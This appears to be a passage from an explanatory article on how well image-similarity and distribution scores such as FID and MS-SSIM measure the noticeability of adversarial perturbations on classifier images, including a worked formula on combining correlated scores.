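FID ranks the attacks in exactly the same order as their success at fooling classifiers. The attacks were designed to change what classifiers compute, and one of the classifiers attacked was Inception-V3, the type of network FID uses. FID may therefore partly measure how well an attack fools classifiers rather than how the pictures look.

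Other scores are redundant for ranking the seven attacks, since MS-SSIM and LF put them in the same order. Stein and colleagues found similar redundancy among distribution measures. The Fréchet distance, a version of it corrected for sample size, and the kernel distance gave nearly the same rankings of image generators.

Repetition limits what a combination can achieve. Suppose k scores each have a correlation of r with how noticeable a change is, and a correlation of c with each other. On a common scale, their average has a correlation with noticeability of

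r√k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1)c)

| Nine scores, each with r = 0.3 | Correlation of their average with noticeability |
|---|---|
| Related only through noticeability (c = 0.09) | 0.69 |
| Moderately repetitive (c = 0.5) | 0.40 |
| Very repetitive (c = 0.7) | 0.35 |

Nine weak scores can combine into a fairly good one, but only if their errors are largely unrelated. Six of Dai and colleagues' nine scores share a weakness when the original is unavailable. A plausible colour filter would do badly on most of them, so a simple vote would count it as conspicuous. Including scores that rate more noticeable alterations as less noticeable makes the combined score even less accurate, as SCOOTER's combined ranking shows.

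Multiple scores are more useful for comparing two versions of the same noise attack. Dai and colleagues modified each of the seven attacks, and all nine scores improved for six of them. For PGD, FID got slightly worse and the other eight improved. The modified noise is therefore probably fainter or less conspicuous, but people might still notice it. The improvements may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose the setting for each attack that scored best on the same 1,000 pictures. They acknowledge that their scores aren't equivalent to human perception and call studies with people the natural next step.

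A better combination would weight each score by how well it predicts human judgements. Researchers could fit these weights to the more than 34,000 ratings that Fazlija and colleagues have published. They would then need to test the combined score on kinds of attack left out of the fitting, since a formula that works for recoloured pictures may fail on noise or patches.
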